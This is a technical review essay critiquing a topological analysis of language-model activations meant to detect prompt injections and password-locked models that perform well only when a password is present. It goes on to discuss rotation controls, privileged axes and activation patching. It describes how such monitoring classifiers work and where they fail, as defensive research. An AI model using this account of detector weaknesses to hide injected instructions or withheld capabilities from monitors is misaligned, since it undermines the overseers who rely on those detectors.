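| 16 | +0.24 | +0.005 | −155 |
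| 24 | +0.57 | +0.012 | −154 |
| 32 | +14.7 | +0.32 | −166 |

If the injected cloud were only a magnified copy of the ordinary one, it would have the same number of loops, and they would start later and last longer by the same percentage. The starts and lengths in the table come close to this. From layer 16 on, the added length is about 2% of the added starting distance, and loops in ordinary clouds are also short relative to their starting distance. In another set of ordinary prompts that Fay and colleagues measured at layer 16, the median loop start was 69.4 and the median end was 71.6, about 3% higher.

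The drop in the number of loops is therefore the best evidence that the cloud changed in shape as well as size. Entropy is also lower for injected prompts, but this adds little evidence. The 0.19 drop in entropy at layer 16 is what we would expect if the cloud had 18% fewer loops with the same relative lengths.

The number of loops is also the least consistent part of the signature across models. In Phi3-mini, injected prompts have fewer loops up to layer 24 but 136 more at layer 32. In LLaMA3 70B, the direction of the difference varies from layer to layer with no dominant trend. The pattern of longer loops reverses at layer 32 in Mixtral. Only the wider spacing holds in all six models. LLaMA3 70B has 80 layers, so all five measured layers lie in its first half, and its late layers may behave differently.

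The wider spacing may arise because the injected prompts are more varied, which should make their activations more varied too. Each one contains an extra task that the ordinary prompts lack, and these tasks come from several benchmarks. A third group of prompts with equally varied but harmless extra tasks would separate the effect of injection from the effect of variety.

Fay and colleagues also tested layer 16 of Mistral with injected prompts from a public competition. They found 12 loops in the ordinary cloud and 4 in the injected one. But the ordinary cloud had 64 0-bars and the injected one had 50, so the clouds differed in their number of distinct points, and a smaller cloud tends to have fewer loops and wider gaps whatever the prompts contain. The average end of the 0-bars fell from 55.4 to 51.7 rather than rising as expected, although the median rose from 56.1 to 58.9. The researchers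 attribute this to a few injected prompts that lie very close together. The gap between the median start and the median end of the loops shrank from 2.2 to 1.3, which does not support the claim that the remaining loops last longer.

### Locked and unlocked states

For the other comparison, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions to answer correctly only if the prompt contains a password. A model is "unlocked" when the prompt contains the password and "locked" otherwise.

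In LLaMA3, the locked state resembles the injected prompts. Its loops start later than those of the unlocked state at all five layers, and it has between 3 and 135 fewer of them. In Mistral, this holds only at layers 1 and 8. At the other three layers, loops start later in the unlocked state, by 0.04 at layer 16, 0.67 at layer 24 and 14.6 at layer 32. The shift at layer 32 is about as large as the one that injected prompts produced at that layer, but here the unlocked state, in which the model works normally, resembles the injected prompts. The number of loops hardly differs between the two states in Mistral's late layers.

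Fay and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the spacing statistic changes sign. The classifier still separates the two states perfectly because it learns a new rule for each model and layer and can use a difference in either direction. It can therefore be perfectly accurate in every model even when the shape changes in opposite ways, so the abstract's claim of a consistent signature under both kinds of attack is too strong.

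This comparison is also limited because only the unlocked prompts contain the password, so the texts differ as well as the model's state. The activations came from held-out questions, and if there were fewer than 4,096 of these, every subsample of that size must contain repeats. The 64 subsamples would then be near copies of one another, which would make the two groups easy to separate.

### What the perfect accuracy measures

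The classifier in the global analysis classifies subsamples of 4,096 prompts, either all ordinary or all injected, rather than single prompts. Averaging over a subsample makes tiny differences easy to detect. Suppose some measurement is higher for injected prompts by a tenth of its standard deviation. A threshold halfway between the two averages classifies single prompts with 52% accuracy. The average over 4,096 independent prompts has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same difference is 6.4 standard deviations, and the threshold classifies subsamples with 99.9% accuracy.

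The subsamples also overlap. The collection has about 62,000 prompts, and each condition has 64 subsamples of 4,096 prompts. If half the collection is ordinary and half injected, a typical prompt appears in eight or nine subsamples. Fay and colleagues trained on 70% of the subsamples and tested on the rest, so more than 99% of the prompts in a test subsample would also appear in at least one training subsample.

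This overlap alone doesn't explain the result. In a check on Mistral, Fay and colleagues needed only 30 subsamples of 100 prompts per condition for perfect classification at layers 16 and 32. At that size, fewer than one in ten test prompts would also appear in the training data. Layer 1 required more data. So the difference between the two populations of prompts is real, at least beyond the first layer. But anyone using these barcodes as a detector would first have to collect a hundred prompts, all from the same class.

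The conference version compares the barcodes with linear classifiers, which had the harder task of telling 1,000 single ordinary activations from 1,000 single injected ones. Linear discriminant analysis still reached 99.5% accuracy at layer 1 of Mistral and 100% at the other four layers tested. A linear support vector machine reached 88.8% at layer 1 and logistic regression 87.0%, and both were at or near 100% from layer 8 on. Fay and colleagues say that the barcode summaries generally outperform these methods, particularly in early layers. But the comparison doesn't show which approach is better, because a barcode needs thousands of prompts and the linear methods need only one. A fair test would give the linear methods the average activation of each subsample.

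Some linear baselines scored much lower, down to 62% for logistic regression at layer 8, after the researchers passed the activations through what they call a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It compressed 4,096 numbers into 128 hidden units, whereas the SAEs that researchers use to interpret models have more hidden units than the activations have dimensions. The low scores therefore show how much information strong compression discards and aren't evidence about SAE features.

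Fay and colleagues aim to explain what distinguishes the two classes geometrically. They say that linear classifiers can separate the classes but cannot provide this explanation. In the preprint, they argued that a direct comparison with other techniques was neither feasible nor meaningful. That argument is reasonable, but it means their case depends entirely on interpreting the barcodes rather than on accuracy, and scale and shape are hard to tell apart in the barcodes.

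### Spread around each prompt

Fay and colleagues also measured how the activations vary in the neighbourhood of each prompt. They call this measure the local dispersion ratio, although it has nothing to do with the local analysis of coordinates. It starts from a difference vector, which is the prompt's last-token vector minus the one from a baseline pass. The analyst finds the vector's k nearest neighbours, computes the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of their covariance matrix, from largest to smallest, and divides the sum of all the others by the largest:

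dispersion ratio = (λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 0.25, because most of the variance lies along one direction. Three equal eigenvalues give 2. The ratio doesn't change if all the activations double, which is an advantage over the spacing statistic.

In layers 1 to 8, ordinary prompts had a higher ratio than injected ones. Around layer 16 the order often reversed, depending on how the model responded. Injected prompts had a higher ratio than ordinary ones when the model carried out or ignored the injected instruction, and a lower ratio when it refused. Fay and colleagues suggest that the model uses additional directions to work on an injected instruction, and moves a refused one into a more compact region. This is the only result in the study that links the geometry to the model's behaviour, and it doesn't fit the description of injected activations as having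 larger loops "in fewer directions". At layer 16 of Mistral, injected prompts have fewer loops, but successful injections in the same part of the network spread over more directions locally, so the number of loops doesn't indicate the number of directions.

The statistics have problems, however. Fay and colleagues chose k = 30 because it gave the largest difference between ordinary and injected prompts, which exaggerates that difference unless the test uses new prompts. They tested each layer with Welch's t-test, which assumes independent observations, but nearby prompts share many neighbours.

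I think one of their controls also failed. They randomly split a mix of ordinary and injected prompts into two groups that were meant to be balanced, then compared them. The difference should have been close to zero, as it was when they split only the ordinary prompts or only the injected ones. Instead they found systematic deviations that mirrored the difference between ordinary and injected prompts, and took these as a sign that the ratio captures real geometry. But if the ratio does track injection, the deviations suggest that the two groups contained different shares of injected prompts, which would mean the split wasn't balanced.

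### Plotting one layer against the next

The local analysis needs only one prompt at a time. The analyst saves the last token's residual vector at layer l and again at layer l+1. Coordinate i becomes a point in the plane, with its value at layer l on the horizontal axis and its value at layer l+1 on the vertical axis:

point i = (hᵢ(l), hᵢ(l+1))

A model with 4,096 residual coordinates gives 4,096 points. The total 1-bar persistence is the sum of the lengths of the 1-bars in the barcode of these points. Computing it for each pair of adjacent layers gives a curve over depth for every prompt. Fay and colleagues averaged these curves over 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 injected prompts in Mistral 7B, LLaMA3 8B and Phi3-mini.

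The points are residual coordinates, although the paper calls them neurons. A coordinate that receives no update lies on the diagonal y = x, and any other lies |updateᵢ|/√2 away from it. Fay and colleagues found that the changes centre on zero, so most points lie near the diagonal.

Take a vector with four coordinates. At layer l their values are (0, 1, 0, 1), and at layer l+1 they are (0, 1, 1, 0):

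| Coordinate | Layer l | Layer l+1 | Layer l+1, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four points, (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), are the corners of a unit square, whose single loop gives a total 1-bar persistence of 0.41. Reordering the second layer's values to (0, 1, 0, 1), as in the last column, leaves only two distinct points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no loop. Both orderings contain two zeros and two ones, so they have the same mean and variance, and the loop depends entirely on how the values are paired across the two layers.

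Unlike the barcode of a prompt cloud, this one also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating both vectors together so that the first lies along an axis gives (1.41, 0, 0, 0) and (0.71, 1.22, 0, 0). The lengths of the vectors and the angle between them are unchanged, but their coordinates now give three distinct points and no loop. The loop therefore has no special meaning if the residual coordinates have none.

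The local barcode, however, can be traced back to particular coordinates. Software for persistent homology can return a set of points that surround a given loop, and here each point is a coordinate. Several different sets can surround the same hole, so the coordinates it returns are only candidates. Fay and colleagues draw one such loop for a pair of layers but do not try to interpret the loops they find.

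### What total 1-bar persistence measures

Total 1-bar persistence measures loops, not the amount of change between two layers. A layer that doubled every coordinate would change the whole vector, but all the points would lie on the line y = 2x and form no loops. Loops can form only if coordinates with similar values at one layer have different values at the next.

They don't require an organised pattern, however. Points scattered at random over a region also leave gaps, and each gap counts as a short loop. If N points are scattered over an area A, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to √(A/N) and the number of loops is proportional to N. Multiplying the two gives

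total 1-bar persistence ∝ √(A·N)

With N fixed by the model, the total mostly measures how large an area the points cover.

For normalised activations, that area depends on the correlation ρ between the two layers. If the points follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with unit variance on both axes, the total is proportional to (1 − ρ²)^(1/4). This factor is 0.38 for ρ = 0.99 and 0.56 for ρ = 0.95, so a small drop in correlation raises the total by almost half without any new structure. Real activations are not Gaussian, and a few outlying coordinates can have a large effect, so the formula is only a guide. It still suggests using ρ as a baseline, by computing it for each pair of layers and checking whether the barcode distinguishes the two kinds of prompt any better than ρ does.

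### Results in three models

In Mistral's early layers, ordinary prompts have a higher total 1-bar persistence than injected prompts. The ratio of the ordinary total to the injected total declines with depth, and after about layer 12 the injected prompts have the higher total. Fay and colleagues describe this as a structural phase shift and conclude that injected instructions substantially reconfigure processing in the deeper layers.

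The ratio also declines in LLaMA3, where it crosses 1 at about layer 15 or later. In Phi3-mini it never crosses 1 on raw activations, so ordinary prompts have the higher total at every layer. The crossing therefore occurs in two of the three models, at different depths. A smooth decline through 1 doesn't indicate a sudden transition, because nothing special happens to the activations when the two averages are equal.

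These results use raw activations, and raw totals grow in proportion to the activations. To check for this, Fay and colleagues shifted and scaled each vector to zero mean and unit variance and repeated the analysis. The differences became smaller, and they write in the preprint that the normalised activations show no such trend with depth. They take this as confirmation that the trend reflects changes in shape, not magnitude. I think it suggests the opposite, because if removing differences in magnitude removes the trend, magnitude probably produced most of it. According to the conference version, significant differences between the classes remain after normalising, and these are better evidence of a change in how coordinates are paired. With 1,000 prompts per class, though, even a small difference can be significant.

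As a control, Fay and colleagues randomly permuted the coordinate indices of the normalised vectors. This keeps each layer's values but breaks the pairing between layers, as reordering the second layer did in the four-coordinate example. The difference between ordinary and injected prompts became much smaller, so much of that difference depends on which coordinates are paired. But the permutation also destroys the ordinary correlation between the layers, so this control can't distinguish that correlation from more specific structure. They conclude that the effect relies on "specific neuron-to-neuron pathways", a stronger claim that would need evidence about weights or interventions.

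They also compared layers farther apart, using the average end of the 0-bars. At gaps of one and three layers, the ratio of ordinary to injected prompts differed clearly between the true and permuted pairings. At a gap of ten layers, the two largely overlapped. Fay and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring layers working on similar groups of neurons. A simpler explanation is that, over ten layers, the model adds ten updates to each coordinate of the residual stream, so the original value makes up a smaller part of the sum and the true pairing looks more like a random one.

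### Finding informative layers without labels

Someone monitoring a deployed model doesn't know which prompts contain injected instructions, so they can't compute the difference between ordinary and injected prompts at each layer. Fay and colleagues propose using the variance across all prompts instead. To test this, they pooled both kinds of prompt, computed the variance of the total 1-bar persistence for each pair of adjacent layers, and checked whether the layers with high variance were also the ones where the two kinds differed most.

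The rank correlation between the two quantities was 0.78 in Mistral, 0.50 in Phi3-mini and 0.93 in LLaMA3. In all three models, four of the five layer pairs with the highest variance were also among the five with the largest difference, compared with about one in five expected by chance.

Some of this agreement is guaranteed by arithmetic. If the two classes are equally common, have variances s₁² and s₂², and differ by Δ in their averages, the pooled variance is

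(s₁² + s₂²)/2 + Δ²/4

The pooled variance, which is supposed to predict the difference between the classes, thus includes that difference in one of its two terms. With s₁ = s₂ = 1 and Δ = 2, that term accounts for half of the variance. If only a share q of the prompts is injected, the term becomes q(1 − q)Δ². At one injected prompt in a hundred this is 0.0099Δ², about 1/25 of its value in the balanced sample, and the variance mostly reflects differences among ordinary prompts.

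Scale may also contribute. If some layers have larger raw totals only because their activations are larger, both the variance and the difference will tend to be larger there. The proposal would be more convincing if the variance of ordinary prompts alone identified the same layers, or if the method worked on a stream of prompts with realistically few injections.

### Two different results about loops

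The global and local analyses both count loops, but that alone does not mean one result confirms the other. The table uses raw activations to describe injected prompts relative to ordinary ones.

| Model | Loops in the prompt cloud, layer 8 | Local total 1-bar persistence, early layers | Loops in the prompt cloud, layer 32 | Local total 1-bar persistence, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 119 fewer | lower | 166 fewer | higher |
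| LLaMA3 8B | 80 fewer | lower | 192 fewer | higher |
| Phi3-mini | 59 fewer | lower | 136 more | lower |

In all three models, both measures are lower for injected prompts in the early layers but move in opposite directions in the late layers. Fay and colleagues call the late increase in Mistral a rise in topological complexity, yet they also count the local analysis as support for the claim that injected prompts have simpler activations.

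The results are compatible because the loops are in different sets of points. In the global analysis, a loop is a ring of prompts at one layer. In the local analysis, it is a ring of coordinates for one prompt across two layers. Either can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a layer adds (0, 0, 1, −1) to every prompt's vector. The prompt cloud shifts without changing shape, so its barcode is the same before and after the layer. But a prompt whose vector was (0, 1, 0, 1) now has (0, 1, 1, 0), so the points in its local plot are the four corners of the unit square, which form a loop. Without the update, the plot would have no loop.

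Conversely, if two prompts have identical vectors at both layers, reordering one prompt's coordinates in the same way at both layers leaves the points in its local plot unchanged, so its local barcode stays the same. But the two prompts no longer coincide, so the prompt cloud changes.

Connecting the two results would require showing that the coordinates responsible for the local loops also cause the change in distances between prompts, which the study does not test. The study also does not report how well a local barcode classifies a single prompt. Since the local analysis gives one barcode per prompt, this would be the natural comparison with the linear classifiers.

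No one seems to have independently replicated either analysis yet. In the closest related work, *The Shape of Vulnerability* (2026), Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues report that adversarial inputs alter loops and higher-dimensional voids in models such as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilGPT. They computed persistent homology from attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, rather than from prompt clouds or paired coordinates, so their results can't confirm a change in either.

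## Testing whether individual coordinates are meaningful

When Fay and colleagues plot one layer against the next, they treat each residual coordinate as a unit that can be tracked across layers. That makes sense only if the axes of the residual stream are special. The architecture gives little reason to expect this, because one can choose different axes and adjust the weights so that the model still gives the same outputs. An analyst can test whether the axes matter by repeating a measurement on random axes and checking whether the result changes.

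### Rotating a whole model

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the swap is possible in models with RMSNorm. To compress models, they rotated them so that the least important directions lined up with axes they could delete. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

After dividing a vector by its root mean square, RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. These gains depend on the axes, so they must first be removed. Multiplying entry i of every reading vector by gain i, then setting all the gains to 1, removes them without changing any dot product or the residual stream.

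Now choose any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity, and multiply by Q every vector that the model uses to read from the stream or write to it. These include the token embeddings, the w_in, w_gate and w_out of each MLP neuron, the corresponding vectors in the attention heads, and the vectors u that give the logits. Biases added to a block's output also need multiplying by Q, while biases inside the block stay as they are. The proof follows a token through the model, with x for the normalised copy of h:

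1. The token starts as Qh instead of h.
2. Q preserves length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before and gives Qx.
3. Each neuron reads (Qw_in)·(Qx) = w_inᵀQᵀQx = w_in·x, so its activation n is the same. Attention heads get the same queries, keys and values for the same reason.
4. The neuron writes n·Qw_out, which is Q times its original output.
5. The skip connection gives Qh + Q(update) = Q(h + update), so the next block also starts from Q times the original vector.
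6. At the end, each logit is (Qu)·(Qx) = u·x, as before.

The rotation cancels out before reaching the nonlinearity, so the nonlinearity doesn't have to be compatible with it. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same theorem to run language models with 4-bit numbers, and *GLF-Q* (2026) applies it to vision transformers.

LayerNorm requires an extra step before rotation because it subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, so that RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm. The converted model's residual vectors already have their averages removed, so an analyst working with a model such as GPT-2 should subtract the average from each saved vector before rotating it. Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 models use RMSNorm, so this step is unnecessary for them.

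The theorem also holds in finite-precision arithmetic. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah randomly rotated a trained model and found that its loss, initially about 3.02, changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

### What changes under a rotation

Suppose a layer changes the vector h = (3, 1) to (3, 2). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives different numbers for the same event:

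| | Before the layer | After the layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Rotated axes | (1.41, 2.83) | (0.71, 3.54) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

On the original axes, the layer seems to leave coordinate 1 unchanged and change coordinate 2 by 1. On the rotated axes, both coordinates change by about 0.71 in magnitude. The update has length 1 in both cases. If we plot each coordinate's value in one layer against its value in the next, coordinate 1 lies on the diagonal, at (3, 3), when we use the original axes, but neither coordinate does when we use the rotated axes.

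Rotating the vectors and weights together doesn't change what the model computes. Leaving normalisation aside, a neuron with w_in = (1, 0) gets an input of 3 from the original vector before the layer. After the rotation, its w_in is (0.71, 0.71) and its input is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83, which is also 3. MLP activations, attention weights, logits and the distances between prompts are the same for every choice of axes. However, whether a layer changed coordinate 2 but not coordinate 1 depends on the axes chosen.

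### Why shuffling the indices is a weak control

Fay and colleagues based their claim about specific neuron-to-neuron pathways on a control that shuffled the coordinate indices. But shuffling would disrupt the pairing of coordinates across layers for any choice of axes, even an arbitrary one.

The skip connection can make matching coordinates in adjacent layers strongly correlated even when the axes are arbitrary. On any set of axes, coordinate i at the next layer equals coordinate i at this layer plus an update. If the update is half as long as h and perpendicular to it, the cosine similarity between h(l) and h(l+1) is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the axes, and on random axes it nearly equals the correlation between matching coordinates. Shuffling the indices of one layer reduces this correlation to around zero, give or take 0.016 in a model with 4,096 coordinates.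 The same drop occurs on random axes, so it isn't evidence that individual coordinates are meaningful.

Shuffling one layer's coordinates gives the two layers different axes. The control therefore tests whether the layers share axes, which the architecture guarantees. It can't test whether these particular axes are better than any others.

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) has the same problem. The study ran 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B and correlated each residual coordinate with itself from one half-layer to the next. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. The paper calls this unexpected because the residual stream has no privileged basis, but the skip connection makes such continuity likely on any axes. The cosine similarity of successive vectors also rose with depth.

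They also report that plotting each coordinate's value against its rate of change over the layers produces loops, with an average of 10.74 turns. When they shuffled the layers, the average was about zero. The order of the layers therefore matters, but values along a random direction in the same activations might loop just as often.

### The random-rotation control

A stronger control gives both layers the same new axes. There is no need to alter the model, because the theorem guarantees that a rotated model would produce exactly the vectors Qh. The analyst can work with saved activations:

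1. Draw a random orthogonal matrix Q, with every orientation equally likely.
2. Multiply the residual vectors of all prompts at both layers by this same Q.
3. Normalise the vectors if the original analysis did. This has to come after the rotation, because subtracting the average coordinate depends on the axes.
4. Recompute the statistic, such as the difference in total 1-bar persistence between injected and ordinary prompts.
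5. Repeat with many other rotations, and see where the result on the original axes falls among the results on random ones.

With 99 rotations, an original result more extreme than all of them in the predicted direction has a p-value of 0.01.

We can predict what the plots will look like on random axes. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector behave almost like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. If two vectors are rotated together, their paired coordinates behave like draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian whose shape depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them. Normalising removes the lengths, so the total 1-bar persistence depends on the angle alone, through the factor (1 − ρ²)^(1/4), where ρ is the cosine similarity. This formula was only a rough guide for real activations, but it should be close on random axes. The control therefore measures how much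 of a result follows from lengths and angles.

If injected and ordinary prompts differ by about the same amount on random axes as on the original ones, the difference comes from lengths and angles. It may still be useful for detecting attacks, but cosine similarity would measure it more simply, and there would be no reason to look up which coordinates surround a loop. If the difference is clearly larger on the original axes, these coordinates carry part of the effect, and it would be worth finding out which ones. If it is smaller on the original axes, they matter but partly hide the effect.

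The totals can also differ between original and random axes by the same factor for both kinds of prompt. The original axes are then special, but for reasons unrelated to injection. This could easily happen, since trained models have a few coordinates with very large activations. Suppose one coordinate holds half the variance at both layers. Normalising then shrinks the spread of all the others to 71% of its former size, and total 1-bar persistence falls by about 29%. This reduction does not occur with random axes. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison without the largest coordinates, and should test the difference between the classes rather than the totals.

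Fay and colleagues do not describe a rotation of this kind for their local analysis. Until someone runs one, their normalised results could reflect either a mere difference in angle between successive layers or a real effect in particular coordinates. The second is possible because the axes of trained models have turned out not to be entirely arbitrary.

### Privileged axes in trained models

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah applied a rotation test to a simpler property, the kurtosis of a single residual vector. This is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 4,095 zeros and one non-zero entry has a kurtosis of 4,094. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far above 3 before a random rotation and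 almost exactly 3 afterward.

Something had therefore favoured the original axes, and the researchers looked for the cause. Replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that had a single gain for all coordinates made no real difference. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the first, every block used the same rotation, and the stream had a kurtosis of 3, but high kurtosis reappeared on the axes the blocks used for computation. In the second, each read and write had its own rotation, and the high kurtosis almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need privileged axes to work well.

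That left Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If two weights have a steady gradient of (1, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent moves them in the proportion 1 to 0.1, whatever the axes. Adam moves both by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again moves both weights equally. On the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0). The same gradient gives two different updates, so the axes on which the weights are stored influence what the model learns.

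Later experiments support this explanation. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) reports that a 12-million-parameter model had no privileged residual axes when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, an optimiser that applies a random rotation to the gradients, uses Adam's rule on the result and rotates the update back. They compared it with other optimisers in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Most of these models used a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing.

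| Optimiser | RMSNorm gains | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one in total | modified | 140 |
| RMSProp | one in total | modified | 70 |
| SGD without momentum | one in total | modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | one in total | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | one in total | standard | 323 |

Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers such as Adam the primary cause, and the first four rows support this. The last two rows show that changing the optimiser isn't enough. With one gain per coordinate, as in Llama models, the kurtosis was even higher than with Adam and a single gain. The kurtosis was also high with the standard softmax, although a longer run suggests that much of this came from the first token of each text. In a small Llama-style model, OrthoAdam with the standard softmax left the kurtosis of the other tokens at about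 170, the same as with Adam. Given these results, *S2D* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes extreme activations as preventable artefacts of adaptive optimisers.

### Do privileged coordinates carry information?

High kurtosis means some coordinates are unusually large, but a coordinate could be large on every input and carry no information about the input. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested information content directly in 12 models from six families. They took a target, such as one coordinate of a different model, and found the single residual coordinate that correlated best with it on one set of sentences. They then measured the correlation on other sentences, and repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the residual stream.

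Matching the coordinates of one model to those of another gave an average correlation of 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 on random ones. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. They also better matched the brain activity of people reading the same sentences, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. For linguistic features such as grammatical correctness or how strongly a word evokes the senses, their average advantage was between 0.018 and 0.054, though a few models showed no advantage for some features.

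Original coordinates have a consistent but small advantage over random directions. In the comparison between models, a random direction recovers more than 90% of the correlation that an original coordinate does. Axes optimised for the target do far better than either, which is why the researchers call the original axes only "partially canonical".

Such gaps need careful handling because a random rotation mixes every coordinate into every new axis. If one coordinate of 4,096 has 4,096 times the variance of each of the others, it contributes half the variance of a typical rotated axis and obscures whatever else that axis might have matched. De Varda and colleagues had a related problem with whole tokens. They excluded the first token and any final punctuation because those tokens' vectors were so long that they inflated the results.

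The advantage seems to come mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and the order of their data. Before training, the original axes were ahead by 0.003, which could be chance. By the end they were ahead by 0.014, and the largest increase came after the first 30,000 steps. One possible explanation is that a residual coordinate gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons, so it tends to respond to the same things they do, but no one has tested this.

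These findings make it plausible that some coordinates in the paired plots have a role of their own. But the findings concern what a coordinate represents at a given layer, not how it changes from one layer to the next, so they can't replace the missing control.

### Why MLP neurons are different

The elementwise nonlinearity gives MLP neurons a privileged basis even without training. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive inputs of 1 and −1, so their activations are (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees before the ReLU gives (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves these values unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Neighbouring weights can cancel a rotation of the residual stream before it reaches a nonlinearity, but in the MLP the nonlinearity comes between the rotation and the weights that would have to undo it.

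Some changes to the neurons still leave the output the same. These include reordering the neurons, doubling a ReLU neuron's w_in while halving its w_out, and flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out in a gated neuron. Flipping these signs also reverses the sign of the activation. The sign of a gated neuron's activation therefore can't be interpreted without looking at its output vector, and a larger activation alone doesn't show that one neuron contributes more than another.

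A privileged basis does not by itself make MLP neurons interpretable. A model with random weights has the same privileged basis, but its neurons respond to random mixtures of whatever is in the residual stream. Training can also favour polysemantic neurons. De Varda and colleagues make a similar point about residual coordinates, where a privileged axis may carry more information about some property than a random direction does and still respond to many other properties. Random directions are also a useful benchmark for MLP neurons. If the neurons match a property no better than random directions in the same activation space, their privileged basis does not help find that property.

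Using MLP neurons in the paired plots wouldn't solve the problem of arbitrary axes, because neuron 17 of one layer has no counterpart in the next. The weights are a better place to look for pathways between neurons. After folding in the gains, the dot product of one neuron's w_out with a later neuron's w_in measures how strongly the first writes in the direction the second reads. This value is the same for every set of residual axes, so unlike a loop in a paired plot, it can't be an artifact of the choice of axes.

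## Changing a neuron's activation to measure its effect

The weights show how strongly one neuron could influence another, but not whether it does so on a particular text. The first neuron might be inactive, or later layers might cancel what it writes. To find out, an analyst has to change the first neuron's activation and measure how the output changes. MLP neurons suit this method better than residual coordinates, because the effect of changing a single residual coordinate depends on the choice of axes.

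### A single intervention

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small language models on questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer, Scar, depends on two facts: the main character is Simba, and Scar killed Simba's father. With this question, an experiment on one neuron has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a score for it. Here the score is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba".
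2. Choose a second input that differs in the respect under study. Yavuz used "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", to which the answer is Simba.
3. Run the model on both inputs and save the neuron's activation at the last token.
4. Run the first input again, but replace the neuron's activation with the one from the second input.
5. Subtract the new score from the original score. The difference is the neuron's effect.

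This is activation patching. The first input is usually called the clean input.

The choice of score can change the conclusion. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and patching lowers the logit difference by 2. If it falls from 4 to 2, the probability of the correct answer drops from 98% to 88%. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 73% to 27% and the model's answer changes. Accuracy changes only in the second case, although the effect in logits is the same in both. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the score or the way of constructing the second input could greatly change which components appear to matter.

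### A later neuron that compensates

Suppose neuron a has an activation of 2.0 on the clean input and 0.5 on the other input, and adds 0.8a to the score. A later neuron, b, takes a's output as input and adds ReLU(0.9 − 0.5a) to the score. On the clean input, b adds 0 because 0.9 − 1.0 is negative, so the score is 1.6.

Patching a to 0.5 reduces its own contribution from 1.6 to 0.4. But the patch also turns b on, which adds 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, so the score falls from 1.6 to 1.05 and the measured effect is 0.55. If b had stayed off, the effect would have been 1.2.

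The 0.55 is the total effect, and the 1.2 is the direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect, which here is −0.65. Measured by the total effect, a seems to account for about a third of the score, but measured by the direct effect, it seems to account for three quarters. The total effect is the right number for predicting how the output changes when a does, and the direct effect is the right one for describing what a itself writes.

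### What to put in the neuron's place

Patching is one of several ways to replace an activation. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation uses its average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on a randomly drawn input. If the dataset consists of the two inputs in equal proportion, they give four different effects for the same neuron:

| Replacement | Value of a | Score | Effect |
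|---|---|---|---|
| Patching from the other input | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 1.25 | 1.275 | 0.325 |
| Resampling, averaged over draws | 2.0 or 0.5 | 1.325 | 0.275 |

Zero ablation treats an activation of zero as the absence of a signal. This is reasonable for a ReLU neuron that is usually off, but a neuron that is always active never has an activation of zero. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can move a model away from its natural activations and so undermine the analysis. Any damage to the model's output may then come from the unusual value, whatever the neuron normally does.

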